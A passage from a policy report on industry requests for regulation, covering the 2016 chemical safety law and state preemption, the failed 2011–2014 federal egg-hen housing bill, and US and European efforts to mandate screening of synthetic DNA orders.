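Days after Udall and Vitter introduced their bill, Hearst Newspapers reported that Udall's office had circulated a draft as a Word file whose properties named the American Chemistry Council as the "company" of origin (summarised in Food Packaging Forum's *Authorship of chemicals bill questioned*). A spokeswoman for the council replied that "anyone could have put that" in the file (Michigan Public, 2015). At the hearing, Boxer, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the industry had produced the bill.

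Boxer put the Hearst article into the Senate's official record in May 2016, and Udall replied there the same day. In *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Bill*, Udall (2016) said the implication was false because he and the other sponsors had written the bill themselves. They had circulated drafts for more than three years to environmental groups, trial lawyers, state officials, the EPA and industry, all of which sent comments. He quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had investigated the charge and found that environmentalists had submitted drafts too.

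The file properties show that someone at the council, or someone using its software, probably created or saved a version of the document, but they can't show who wrote which clause. One would expect a trade body that had asked for a law to suggest wording for it. The terms of the bill are better evidence of the industry's influence, and they became less favourable to the industry in the weeks after the story appeared.

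### The votes of 2015 and 2016

Three Democratic senators, Sheldon Whitehouse, Jeff Merkley and Cory Booker, negotiated changes to the bill with its sponsors in April 2015. The biggest changes somewhat narrowed its preemption provisions, according to *Amended Udall-Vitter TSCA Reform Bill Reaches Senate Floor*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The committee approved the bill 15 to 5 on 28 April, with votes from all three senators, Tom Carper of Delaware and every Republican member.

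| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2015 | House committee approves its own bill | 47–0 |
| 23 June 2015 | House passes it | 398–1 |
| 17 December 2015 | Senate passes a version of Udall–Vitter | No objection |
| 24 May 2016 | House passes the agreed text | 403–12 |
| 7 June 2016 | Senate passes the agreed text | Voice vote |

Negotiations took five months between the Senate's first vote and the final House vote. James Inhofe of Oklahoma, who chaired the Senate committee, called preemption "the most contentious issue of the negotiations" and the linchpin of the deal (K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue*, 2016). A hold by Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky then briefly delayed the final Senate vote (Morgan Lewis' *Congress Sends Chemical Safety Reform Legislation to Be Signed into Law*).

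The usual causes of long delays had little to do with this one. One committee in each chamber handled the main bills, so committees did not compete for jurisdiction. Congress's auditors had been recommending specific changes since at least 2005, so members knew what was wrong with the old law. The industry had a well-funded trade body that worked on the issue for seven years. Distrust of that body made every preemption clause suspect, but four Democratic senators supported the bill once those clauses were narrowed.

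### When a state may act

The flame retardant TCEP, which can cause kidney cancer and harm fertility, shows how the 2016 law divides authority. The EPA designated it a high-priority chemical in December 2019 and published the final scope of its review, a list of the uses and dangers it would consider, in August 2020 (EPA). Under the law, the agency has three years from designation to finish the review and can extend that by up to six months. Suppose a state wants to ban TCEP in a product the review covers.

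| Stage of the federal review | Dates for TCEP | May the state adopt a new ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final scope | Until August 2020 | Yes |
| From the scope until the EPA finishes or its deadline passes | August 2020 to December 2022, or June 2023 with the extension | No, unless the EPA grants a waiver |
| Until a federal rule takes effect | From then on | Yes, but the federal rule will displace it |
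| After a federal rule takes effect | – | No, unless the EPA grants a waiver |

The EPA published its evaluation in September 2024, at least 15 months late, and found that TCEP poses an unreasonable risk. The federal rule that follows such a finding stops states from acting, but the finding itself does not. If the EPA had found no unreasonable risk, its formal decision would have displaced state restrictions on the uses it had reviewed, and manufacturers would have had a national decision that imposed no new limits.

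The second row is the "pause" that the House bill had left out. The pause ends at the deadline even if the EPA is late, so the agency cannot block the states for years by starting a review and neglecting it. A state can also ask for a waiver during the pause, and the EPA must grant it if, for example, the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science and its rule would not unduly burden interstate trade or break federal law. If the agency does not answer within 110 days, the waiver takes effect ten days later. A waiver is harder to get after a final federal rule, because the state must show "compelling conditions" and the EPA may still refuse.

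The amended preemption section protects older state laws more than new ones. A state may keep enforcing any restriction on a specific chemical that it imposed before 22 April 2016. It may also keep acting under any state law that was in force on 31 August 2003, which protects California's Proposition 65, a law requiring warnings about toxic chemicals. States may copy a federal rule and enforce it themselves, and may require companies to report information that the EPA does not require. People who say a chemical injured them can still sue.

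In an important gain for manufacturers, the new law ended the power states had under the 1976 act to ban a chemical outright even after the EPA had regulated it. States cannot go further than the EPA on the uses and risks it has dealt with, but they remain free to regulate the rest.

### What each side got

The new law required the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering cost, and it dropped the old requirement to choose the least burdensome restriction. But the Congressional Research Service (2016) cautioned that the results would depend on resources, since the law guaranteed no new money and even the fees from industry needed Congress's approval each year.

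Reviews have been slow. Of the 20 chemicals the EPA designated for evaluation in 2019, TCEP was the first to get a final evaluation, which took almost five years (EPA, 2024). The agency had begun evaluating an earlier group of ten in 2016. Slow reviews disappoint health groups, but they also deprive manufacturers of the uniform market they wanted, because states keep their powers over every chemical the EPA has not reached. Toxic-Free Future, an environmental group, criticizes the law in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026) for cutting state authority too far, but concludes that states can still take the lead on many, if not most, chemicals.

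Finished rules have not been secure either. On 15 September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, one of the first ten chemicals, along with the risk finding behind it. The court found that substantial evidence did not support the agency's analysis (Bergeson, 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). It had struck down the asbestos rule on the same ground in 1991. Industry won the case, but the 2024 rule presumably no longer displaces state law, so companies may face several state rules instead of one federal rule.

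Since 2016, manufacturers have complained mainly about the rules for new chemicals. Dooley had told the Senate in 2011 that the old law's rules for them worked well, and the House bill of 2015 left those rules alone, but the final law changed them. The EPA must now make a formal determination about each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it, and companies say the reviews take too long.

The chemical industry has asked Congress to change the law again. In January 2026, House Republicans released a draft that would speed up decisions on new chemicals and change the criteria for regulating new and existing ones. The American Chemistry Council backed it within days (Chemical Processing's *ACC Backs House Bill Aimed at Reforming TSCA Reviews* (2026)). At the hearing on 22 January, the health scientist Tracey Woodruff testified that the changes would "significantly weaken the law" (Woodruff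 (2026)). Democrats on the subcommittee overwhelmingly opposed the draft (Borst's *Hearing shows partisan divide over TSCA reforms* (2026)). The Senate committee released its own draft in February and tied it to renewing the EPA's power to collect fees. Democrats there argued that the agency had too few staff to carry out any overhaul.

Neither draft had become law when Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. In *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger changes to the act.

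## Hen housing, 2011 to 2014

In July 2011 the main trade group for American egg farmers and the country's largest animal protection organisation jointly asked Congress to regulate the cages of laying hens. They wanted a standard for animal welfare, not product safety. The egg group's chairman, David Lathem, later told senators that eggs were already very safe and that he did not expect larger cages to change that. The request is still worth comparing with the food, cigarette and chemical cases because the producers' leaders had settled most of the usual disputes before they went to Congress, by agreeing on detailed terms with their main critic. The bill failed mainly because beef and pork producers opposed it, even though it did not cover them.

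### The agreement

The United Egg Producers (UEP) was a cooperative whose members raised 90% to 95% of the country's laying hens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Table Egg Production and Hen Welfare*. About 95% of American eggs came from hens in conventional "battery" cages, wire enclosures that typically held six to ten birds. The hens had an average of 67 square inches of floor each, less than three-quarters of a sheet of letter paper. About 50 million hens had only 48 square inches each, according to *Agri Marketing*'s announcement of the deal.

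The Humane Society of the United States (HSUS) had campaigned against these cages since 2005 and insisted on cage-free housing. It dropped that demand in the agreement the two groups signed on 7 July 2011. They would ask Congress to require "enriched" cages with perches, nesting boxes and scratching areas. White hens would get at least 124 square inches each, and the larger brown hens would get 144. The whole industry would have to comply by the end of 2029, which the two groups estimated would cost about $4 billion (Los Angeles Times' *Humane Society, egg industry want law to standardize henhouses* (2011)).

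The standard would apply in every state, and nobody could sell eggs that did not meet it. Under the bills that followed, each carton would also say whether the eggs came from free-range hens, cage-free hens, hens in enriched cages or caged hens. These labels would become compulsory a year after enactment, long before most farmers had to replace their cages, so many would have spent years selling cartons marked "eggs from caged hens". In return, HSUS suspended its ballot campaigns in Oregon and Washington and promised not to start others and not to sue or investigate UEP's members.

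### Why the egg farmers asked

Egg farmers had spent millions of dollars in 2008 fighting Proposition 2, a California ballot measure sponsored by HSUS, and nearly 64% of voters approved it. The measure required California farmers to give hens enough room to turn around and extend their limbs from 2015. A second California law, passed in 2010, extended the requirement to all whole eggs sold in the state, including those from elsewhere. Michigan voted to phase out conventional cages by 2019, and Ohio agreed to stop farmers from building new ones.

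Greg Herbruck, a Michigan farmer who sold eggs in about 30 other states, testified in July 2012 that he feared he would need "a chicken house for every state". The Senate Agriculture Committee's *S. 3239--Egg Products Inspection Act Amendments of 2012* (2013) is the full record of that hearing, the only one on the Senate bill. Twenty-four states allowed ballot initiatives, and the farmers did not expect to win them. "They are killing us," said Joe Miller, general counsel of the large producer Rose Acre Farms, quoted in Roll Call's *Standards for Hens Worry Other Livestock Groups* (2013).

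UEP ran a voluntary certification programme that set a minimum space per hen, so it could in principle have raised the minimum itself. But plaintiffs in antitrust suits accused it of using that programme to cut production and push up prices. Its president, Gene Gregory, said UEP had not negotiated a voluntary standard for enriched cages because those suits were unresolved. A federal mandate would have let the whole industry change at the same time without the antitrust risk. A voluntary standard also could not have prevented another ballot initiative.

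### The farm bills of 2012 to 2014

Representative Kurt Schrader of Oregon, a former veterinarian, introduced the first bill on 23 January 2012. ProPublica lists 131 Democratic and 24 Republican cosponsors, but the bill got no further than a subcommittee. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California introduced a matching bill in May.

Supporters hoped to attach their text to the farm bill, the package of agricultural and food programmes that Congress renews about every five years. The farm bill gets floor time that a bill about hens would struggle to get alone. In June 2012 the Senate considered 77 amendments to its farm bill, but not Feinstein's. She reportedly withdrew it on the understanding that the Agriculture Committee would take up the subject, and the committee held its hearing the next month.

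The best chance came in spring 2013. Feinstein and Schrader reintroduced their bills on 25 April. Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, who chaired the Agriculture Committee and cosponsored Feinstein's bill, told livestock groups that she planned to put the text in her draft of the farm bill. The president of the National Cattlemen's Beef Association replied that his group would work to defeat the entire farm bill if the egg language stayed in. Senator Mike Johanns of Nebraska also warned that the language "will bring the farm bill down". Stabenow removed it before the committee met on 14 May. The cattlemen's lobbyist still considered this only a "short-term victory" and prepared to fight an amendment (Brownfield Ag News' *Stabenow backs off, but egg bill fight is not over* (2013)). Feinstein submitted one, but the Senate did not consider it.

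Roll Call doubted that the livestock groups could defeat the farm bill by themselves, but they did not have to prove that they could. Stabenow was responsible for a bill that mattered to every farm state, and she was presumably unwilling to put it at even modest risk for a hen standard.

The House Agriculture Committee favoured almost the opposite policy. Steve King of Iowa, the leading state for both eggs and pork, won an amendment in 2012 and again in 2013 that would have stopped states from imposing their own production standards on farm goods from other states. It would have overridden California's rule on eggs from elsewhere without creating a federal standard. Farmers in strict states would have had to compete with cheaper eggs from lenient ones, which Herbruck said would be "an economic death sentence for our farm". Representative Jeff Denham of California tried to replace King's text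 with the egg bill, but the Rules Committee refused. The House passed King's amendment in July 2013, but negotiators dropped it the following January, and the final farm bill contained neither policy.

UEP gave up in February 2014 and ended its partnership with HSUS, according to Agri-Pulse's *Egg producers, Humane Society end joint effort on egg bill* (2014). It had pursued the law for two years and seven months. A fight between committees did not cause the failure, since only one committee in each chamber handled the bill. Congress also had a workable draft, since the bill specified the floor space for each hen to the square inch.

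### The argument about precedent

In December 2011, eight farm groups, including the cattlemen, the National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, wrote to the House Agriculture Committee to oppose the deal. By the July 2012 hearing, 94 state and national organisations, most of which had no hens, had signed a letter of opposition. Kristina Butts, a lobbyist for the cattlemen, said that no federal statute yet covered production practices "and we want to keep it that way" (AgWired's *NCBA Says Egg Deal Opens Pandora's Box* (2012)). The swine veterinarians' association, which also opposed the bill, wrote that the objections centred on putting production standards into federal law rather than on the welfare standards themselves (AASV's *Senate Refuses to Consider Egg Bill Amendment*).

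UEP called the fear of a precedent "hypothetical and baseless" and promised that both it and HSUS would oppose adding any other species (Bottemiller (2012), in *Livestock Groups, Egg Industry at Odds Over HSUS Deal*). The 2013 bills also exempted pork, beef, turkey, dairy and other livestock by name. These assurances did not persuade the opponents, who were worried about later legislation.

Lathem made a better argument at the hearing, which was that Congress had always treated each farm product separately. It supported the price of milk but not of beef or pork, he said, and it let the Food and Drug Administration police safety on egg farms but not on pig farms. He also doubted that the committee would have held a hearing if HSUS had wanted the bill and egg farmers had opposed it. The record supports him, since members had introduced three bills on the treatment of farm animals without an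 industry deal in the two previous Congresses, and none became law. So pork producers could probably have blocked a federal rule on pigs as long as they stayed united against it.

But pork producers had good reason to think that activists would turn to them next. Proposition 2 and Michigan's law had both covered breeding pigs and veal calves as well as hens. Animal welfare groups had already persuaded McDonald's to drop, by 2022, suppliers that kept pregnant sows in narrow stalls. Chris Wall, a pork lobbyist, called the egg agreement a "blueprint" for HSUS, and pointed out that a federal law is harder to reverse than a company's buying policy. The promise to leave other species out would not have prevented a different group from asking a later Congress for a pig bill, and opponents of that bill could no longer have said that federal law never tells farmers how to house their animals.

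Opposition made sense even if the fear was unlikely to come true. Suppose a federal rule on sow housing would cost pork producers $3 billion, and the egg bill raised the chance of such a rule by two percentage points. Their expected loss would be $60 million, and they would gain nothing from the bill. Opposing it also cost little, because the beef and pork groups already had lobbyists in Washington and members in nearly every farm district who could call their representatives.

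Opponents of the federal hen bill may have misjudged where the threat to them came from. The laws that threatened them came from voters and state legislatures, and defeating the bill did nothing to stop those laws.

### Dissent among egg farmers and animal advocates

The egg industry was less united than UEP's share of production suggests. UEP's executive committee approved the deal in several votes. The votes were not unanimous, and none was put to the general membership. The board members who voted in favour reportedly represented 45% of the industry. At a later UEP meeting in Washington, after two days of speeches urging members to lobby for the bill, the trade journalist O'Keefe was surprised by the "lack of enthusiasm in the room" (*Egg producers need to rally to pass the Egg Bill*). Still, producers who managed nearly half of the nation's hens travelled to Washington for the July 2012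 hearing.

Amon Baer, a Minnesota farmer with 300,000 hens and a seat on the UEP's own board, testified there for a small group of egg farmers who opposed the bill. He objected mainly to the timetable. His nephew had recently installed conventional cages and could keep using them at 67 square inches a hen until 2029. His son, who wanted to take over Baer's farm, would have to buy new cages, and the minimum for those would rise every three years, from 78 square inches to 124. Baer expected his son's eggs to cost two to four cents a dozen more than his nephew's. The bill favoured farmers who had invested before it, much as the cigarette law exempted products already on sale.

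Baer also thought the law would "push the small farmer out of business so there is less production". Only farms with fewer than 3,000 hens were exempt, and his was not one of them. UEP's consultants estimated that the industry would have to invest an extra $2.6 billion, and that a dozen eggs would cost about six cents more in shops by 2030. Opponents put the industry's cost at $8 billion to $10 billion. Part of the disagreement was about how long cages last. Eric Benson, a California producer, told the senators that his wore out after about 20 years and would need replacing anyway, while Baer said his nephew's would last more than 30.

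Some animal advocates opposed the deal because it kept hens in cages. The Humane Farming Association objected in *Senator Feinstein's Egg Bill (S. 3239) Faces Strong Opposition* that the bill would override Proposition 2 and the voters who had passed it. After UEP gave up, the association alleged in *Industry Drops Egg Bill* (2014) that the egg producers had never expected the bill to pass and had only wanted HSUS on record as endorsing enriched cages. The endorsement was certainly useful to the producers. But UEP extended the agreement several times and was still looking for another bill to attach its text to after the 2013 farm bill votes, as WATTAgNet's *Egg Bill isn't dead yet, says United Egg Producers president* reports, which suggests that it did want the legislation to pass.

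### State laws and the pork industry since 2014

While the bill was failing, the WATTAgNet trade commentary *With or without the Egg Bill, US egg industry will change* warned egg farmers that doing nothing could lead to a cage-free industry. After years of pressure from HSUS and other groups, many food companies later announced that they would buy only cage-free eggs (The Poultry Site's *Farming in focus*). In 2016, 78% of Massachusetts voters approved strict housing rules, and in 2018, 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12. Proposition 12 required cage-free housing for hens from 2022, which made even the enriched cages of the 2011 agreement illegal in California. *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026), a statement from Humane World Action Fund, the former lobbying arm of HSUS, reports similar laws in 14 other states.

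The two ballot measures also banned the sale of most pork from the offspring of crated sows, wherever the farm was. The pork industry sued California and Massachusetts seven times, according to the essay *Save our pigs*. The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, which had both fought the egg bill, brought the case that reached the Supreme Court. They relied on the "dormant Commerce Clause", a doctrine that the Constitution limits how states can burden interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law on the subject (Dowell Lashmet, 2025). The court upheld California's rule in 2023.

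That left Congress. In 2025 Representative Ashley Hinson of Iowa introduced the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from setting housing rules for meat producers elsewhere. The House passed nearly identical language in its 2026 farm bill, but the Senate committee left it out of its version. On 6 December 2026 Humane World Action Fund, citing media reports, announced that the final package omitted it too. The group counted this as the fifth failed attempt since 2008 to override such state laws.

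The pork producers would not accept the egg bill's national standard, which offered farmers a single rule in exchange for better housing. The Save Our Bacon Act, like the King amendment they supported in 2013, would displace state rules without setting a federal standard, so supporting it was consistent with that objection. More than 5,300 farmers and producers opposed federal overrides of state rules, according to Humane World Action Fund. Some had presumably paid for new housing already and did not want to compete with farms that had not.

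## Screening of DNA orders, 2009 to 2026

American makers of synthetic DNA have not faced an opponent like the pork producers, and many of the largest already do what a screening law would require. Even so, Congress has not passed one. The White House issued stricter rules in November 2026, but they apply only to buyers who receive federal research money.

DNA synthesis companies chemically build DNA from a genetic sequence that a researcher submits online, then ship it. Other firms sell benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. Someone could order the genetic material of a deadly virus or the instructions for making a toxin. *Screening* means comparing each order with databases of dangerous organisms and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

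Worry about synthetic DNA goes back to 2002, when American scientists used it to build a working virus. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), Congress responded in 2004 by banning anyone from making the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that DNA makers feared that filling an innocent order could be a felony. In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a fragment of viral DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, delivered to a house in London.

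### The consortium's protocol and its cost

Seven companies formed an industry group that summer. They and the FBI worked out how to report suspicious orders, but the group depended on volunteer labour and gradually became inactive, according to "Double-Edged DNA" in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Five German firms started another group in 2007 and drafted a code of conduct under which human experts would examine doubtful orders.

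In 2009 two of the largest DNA manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, announced a faster screening system that saved money by leaving out experts. Critics said it was less effective than what many firms were already doing, and the journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". The system's backers withdrew it by September.

On 19 November 2009 the same two companies joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol kept expert review, and members agreed to screen every order and customer, refuse and report suspicious requests, keep records for eight years and obey existing laws on dangerous organisms. The trade publication GEN reported at the time that the five founders made 80% of all synthesized genes. GeneArt's chief executive said in the founding statement that the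 industry's growth "depends on an impeccable safety record" (Bionity, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*).

A good safety record benefits every DNA company, but only the firms that screen pay for it. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, point out that these firms can also lose customers who want fast delivery and few questions. The disadvantage has grown as DNA has become cheaper and labour more expensive, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. For example, a hypothetical $10 check would add 2% to the cost of a $500 order but 10% to the cost of a $100 order.

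The consortium had 23 members by 2022. A company had to demonstrate its screening to join, but the consortium did not require another test afterwards, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes. In 2024 researchers reported that most of the companies they tested, including 12 members, supplied DNA that should have raised concern. The consortium said its members had screened correctly, and called the study misleading because the companies knew the orders came from well-known laboratories.

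Outside the consortium, some companies do not screen at all. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours a mandate, cites expert estimates that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. The share of companies that do not screen may well be higher, since large companies handle most orders. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on the problem, aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad and colleagues, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026).

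### Support for guidance and support for a law

It is hard to say when DNA companies first asked for a binding rule. The founders of the 2006 group intended to lobby for "sensible and well-defined regulation", in the words of Epstein and colleagues, and wanted it in place before anything bad happened. They also wanted to avoid another law like the one on smallpox. This could date the first request to 2006, but it is a later description of the founders' aims, not a public call for a particular rule.

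The IGSC's early statements supported a weaker measure, voluntary guidance. When the Department of Health and Human Services proposed such guidance in November 2009, the consortium replied that the draft largely matched its own protocol. It later testified to a presidential commission that its members would "continue to support its final adoption", according to the transcript. A company that endorses voluntary guidance promises to follow it, but its competitors can still ignore it.

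A trade body can support regulation in principle while opposing an actual bill, as the Maryland Tech Council did in 2021. That February, a state legislator proposed certifying DNA suppliers and fining those that operated without a certificate. The council objected that the subject "requires federal regulation, rather than a patchwork of state laws". No bill in Congress required screening at the time. The sponsors withdrew the Maryland bill in April.

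Clear support from manufacturers for a binding federal law is much more recent. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed screening bills, and cite the February 2026 announcement of a Senate bill that would cover the whole market. In June, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory and to "act this session." The full letter appears in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

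ARI (2026) says leading companies and the IGSC have "long called for policies" to level the playing field, but gives no date. "Policies" could also mean guidance or conditions on federal grants, as well as legislation. The delay so far is only ten months if counted from the February endorsements. The companies had supported screening for 17 years by then, but that is different from asking Congress to require it.

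### Guidance and executive orders, 2006 to 2026

In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the federal government develop and mandate common screening standards, and require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that followed them. An interagency group took up the report in 2007 and chose voluntary guidelines instead. It reasoned that guidelines would be easier to update than a law and would not need a new regulatory apparatus.

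The health department issued the guidance in October 2010. Five years later the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that compliance was widespread and pointed out that a condition on federal grants would give companies a strong incentive to comply, because grantees and contractors bought so much of the DNA. The White House began a review in 2018, but it soon lapsed. The department restarted the review in 2020 and published new guidance in October 2023. The new guidance was still voluntary, but it covered more kinds of genetic material and also addressed customers and the makers of benchtop machines.

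That month President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that finally called for the grant condition. Officials feared that AI would make it easier to misuse biology. In April 2024 Representative Julia Brownley of California organized a letter, signed by five Republicans and five Democrats, urging the White House to act. The White House published its framework on 29 April. Starting on 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that declared they met the framework's requirements.

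President Donald Trump withdrew Biden's order in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the framework's start date, he ordered his staff to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He wanted stronger enforcement and, by November, a strategy for screening purchases made without federal money. Both deadlines passed. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues were still hearing from researchers who disagreed about whether even the voluntary 2023 guidance applied.

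The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, explains the main changes. Suppliers can no longer simply declare that they comply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, will test them and their screening tools. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 if NIST gets the money to carry out its duties.

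Trump's order left screening in the private market unresolved. The November policy states the government's hope that suppliers will screen all orders, but gives it no means of making them do so. Privately funded work accounts for an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A later president could also replace this policy, as Trump replaced Biden's.

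### The bills in Congress

Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced the first bill to propose mandatory screening standards in July 2023. Senators John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd introduced a separate gene synthesis bill the same week. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors | Purpose | Status |
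|---|---|---|---|
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act, 2023 | Eshoo and Markey | Mandatory screening standards | Expired in January 2025 |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, 2025 | Representatives Andrea Salinas and Rich McCormick | Research and voluntary standards | Passed the House in July 2026; with the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, January 2026 | Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar | Mandatory screening by everyone who sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines | With the Senate Commerce Committee |
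| H.R. 10197, August 2026 | Members of both parties | Greater security of synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | With the House Energy and Commerce Committee |

The only bill to pass either chamber would have NIST bring companies, academics and nonprofits together to work out best practices, and would authorise $5 million a year for this until 2031, according to BillTrack50. It would not require anyone to screen orders. Salinas, a Democrat, and McCormick, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House passed it under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. McCormick had introduced an earlier version in 2024 with Representative Yadira Caraveo.

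The Cotton–Klobuchar bill is the first bipartisan bill to require screening across the private sector. The Commerce Department would write the rules and list the sequences that need extra checks. All three current bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January. NTI is already asking the sponsors of the two stronger bills to combine them, hoping for a law early in the next Congress.

### A cheap bill with little pressure behind it

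The DNA synthesis industry was always concentrated enough for its companies to work together. When five firms made 80% of synthesized genes, their average share was 16%, which by Olson's reasoning might have been enough for one of them to pay for a cheap campaign alone. But the industry was small, and a law would have been worth much less to it than federal regulation was to Philip Morris. The history by Epstein and colleagues describes companies commenting on drafts and writing protocols, but no sustained campaign for a bill.

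People outside the DNA industry did much of the campaigning in 2026. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the June letter. The foundation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signers. They were asking for rules on another industry's product, so this report does not count their signatures as an industry's request to be regulated, but they brought the bill more attention than DNA companies could have attracted alone. The three witnesses at a House subcommittee's hearing on biosecurity in September came from two think tanks and a university (House Science Committee, *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity*).

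Screening received little federal attention before AI. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years from 2022. Nobody has caused a disaster with mail-order DNA, so there has been no focusing event. The *Guardian* story embarrassed the industry and prompted calls for regulation, but nobody was hurt. Legislators faced no angry voters, and the companies had no collapse in sales like the one that changed the meat packers' minds in 1906.

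Responsibility for screening is divided. The health department wrote the guidance, the White House sets the grant condition, the Commerce Department controls exports and tests screening tools, and the FBI receives reports of suspicious orders. A panel that included James Diggans of Twist complained that no single federal authority coordinates biosecurity (NTI). In the House, the Science Committee handled the bill on voluntary standards, while Energy and Commerce has the stronger bill. Mehta and Hopkins mention jurisdictional conflict as a general danger for bipartisan bills, but they do not identify a committee or agency that blocked screening to protect its jurisdiction. More likely, the division has left no one with screening as a main responsibility.

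Technical difficulty explains more of the delay here than in the earlier cases. In 2006 the government's advisers said a regulatory framework would be hard to design because scientists did not agree on how to define a dangerous sequence. The National Academies concluded in 2010 that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Officials therefore limited the first guidance to organisms that the law already controlled. When they proposed a broader definition in 2022, several commenters found it ambiguous, and the White House narrowed its own definition between April and September 2024. Beal and Alexanian say that agencies hesitate to enforce screening without an agreed standard, partly because they fear stifling innovation.

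But Congress could have told an agency to write the definition and revise it regularly, as the Cotton–Klobuchar bill would. By 2010, the government could also have adopted a grant condition based on the existing guidance, but the White House did not do so until 2024. The science can explain why officials started with a narrow, voluntary rule, but not why they went 14 years without a binding one.

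Voluntary screening probably reduced the pressure for a law, and so helped to prolong a system in which less careful competitors could undercut the companies that screened. It gave officials in 2007 a reason to think that guidelines would be enough, and the widespread compliance found in 2015 made the gap in screening look small. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the 2010 guidance because it was cheap and adaptable, and argued against stricter oversight. Eleven years later she testified for the Maryland bill.

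The consortium's work has also made a law easier to write. Officials drew on industry protocols for the 2010 guidance, and a 2022 California law directs the state's public universities to consider the IGSC's criteria when they buy DNA. A company that already screens would pay little extra under a mandate. That makes its request more believable than Philip Morris's in 2001, but it also means the mandate would mostly burden its rivals. Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening rules could entrench large suppliers. At least two nonprofit projects provide free screening software, which should lessen that risk, but small firms would still have to pay experts to follow up on flagged orders.

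Some researchers oppose a mandate because they consider the danger small and existing oversight of laboratories sufficient. Epstein and colleagues describe this view but give no sign that its supporters have organised against the bills. Like the telephone tax repeal, mandatory screening may be failing without much opposition. It is competing for time in Congress, which has been passing fewer laws than ever, as Mehta and Hopkins note.

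### Britain and the European Union

Britain has not moved faster than the United States. In October 2024 its government published voluntary screening guidance similar to the American guidance of 2023. British suppliers face no equivalent of the American grant condition, so Britain's rules are now weaker.

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission went further, proposing a Biotech Act that would make every business selling synthetic DNA in the European Union screen its orders. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027, the year the American policy takes full effect. The screening rules are part of a much larger bill to promote European biotechnology. This could help them pass, as the egg farmers hoped the farm bill would help theirs, but it also exposes them to disputes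 over the rest of the bill. New Zealand put a screening mandate into a gene technology bill that has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

A European law would also require American companies that export DNA to screen their European orders, whatever Congress did. A competitor that sold only to private customers in the United States would still have no such duty.

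## Two quick American laws and a slow British one

Of the requests described so far, only the meat packers' in 1906 quickly produced a law. The others were chosen because they stalled, which limits what they can prove about the causes of delay. Suppose producers quarrelled with each other over five of six stalled bills. Those quarrels would not explain the delays if producers quarrelled just as often over bills that passed quickly, and finding that out requires studying the quick bills too.

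Two American laws, on vaccines in 1902 and on toys in 2008, passed within a year of the scandals that prompted them. The licensing of cosmetic procedures in England has been slow, even though the government normally controls Parliament. The English case helps show whether long delays can happen without the features peculiar to Congress.

### Vaccines and antitoxins, 1901 to 1902

At the start of the twentieth century, the two most important biologics (medicines made from living things) were smallpox vaccine, which came from infected calves, and diphtheria antitoxin, which came from the blood of horses. Private companies and some city health departments made both.

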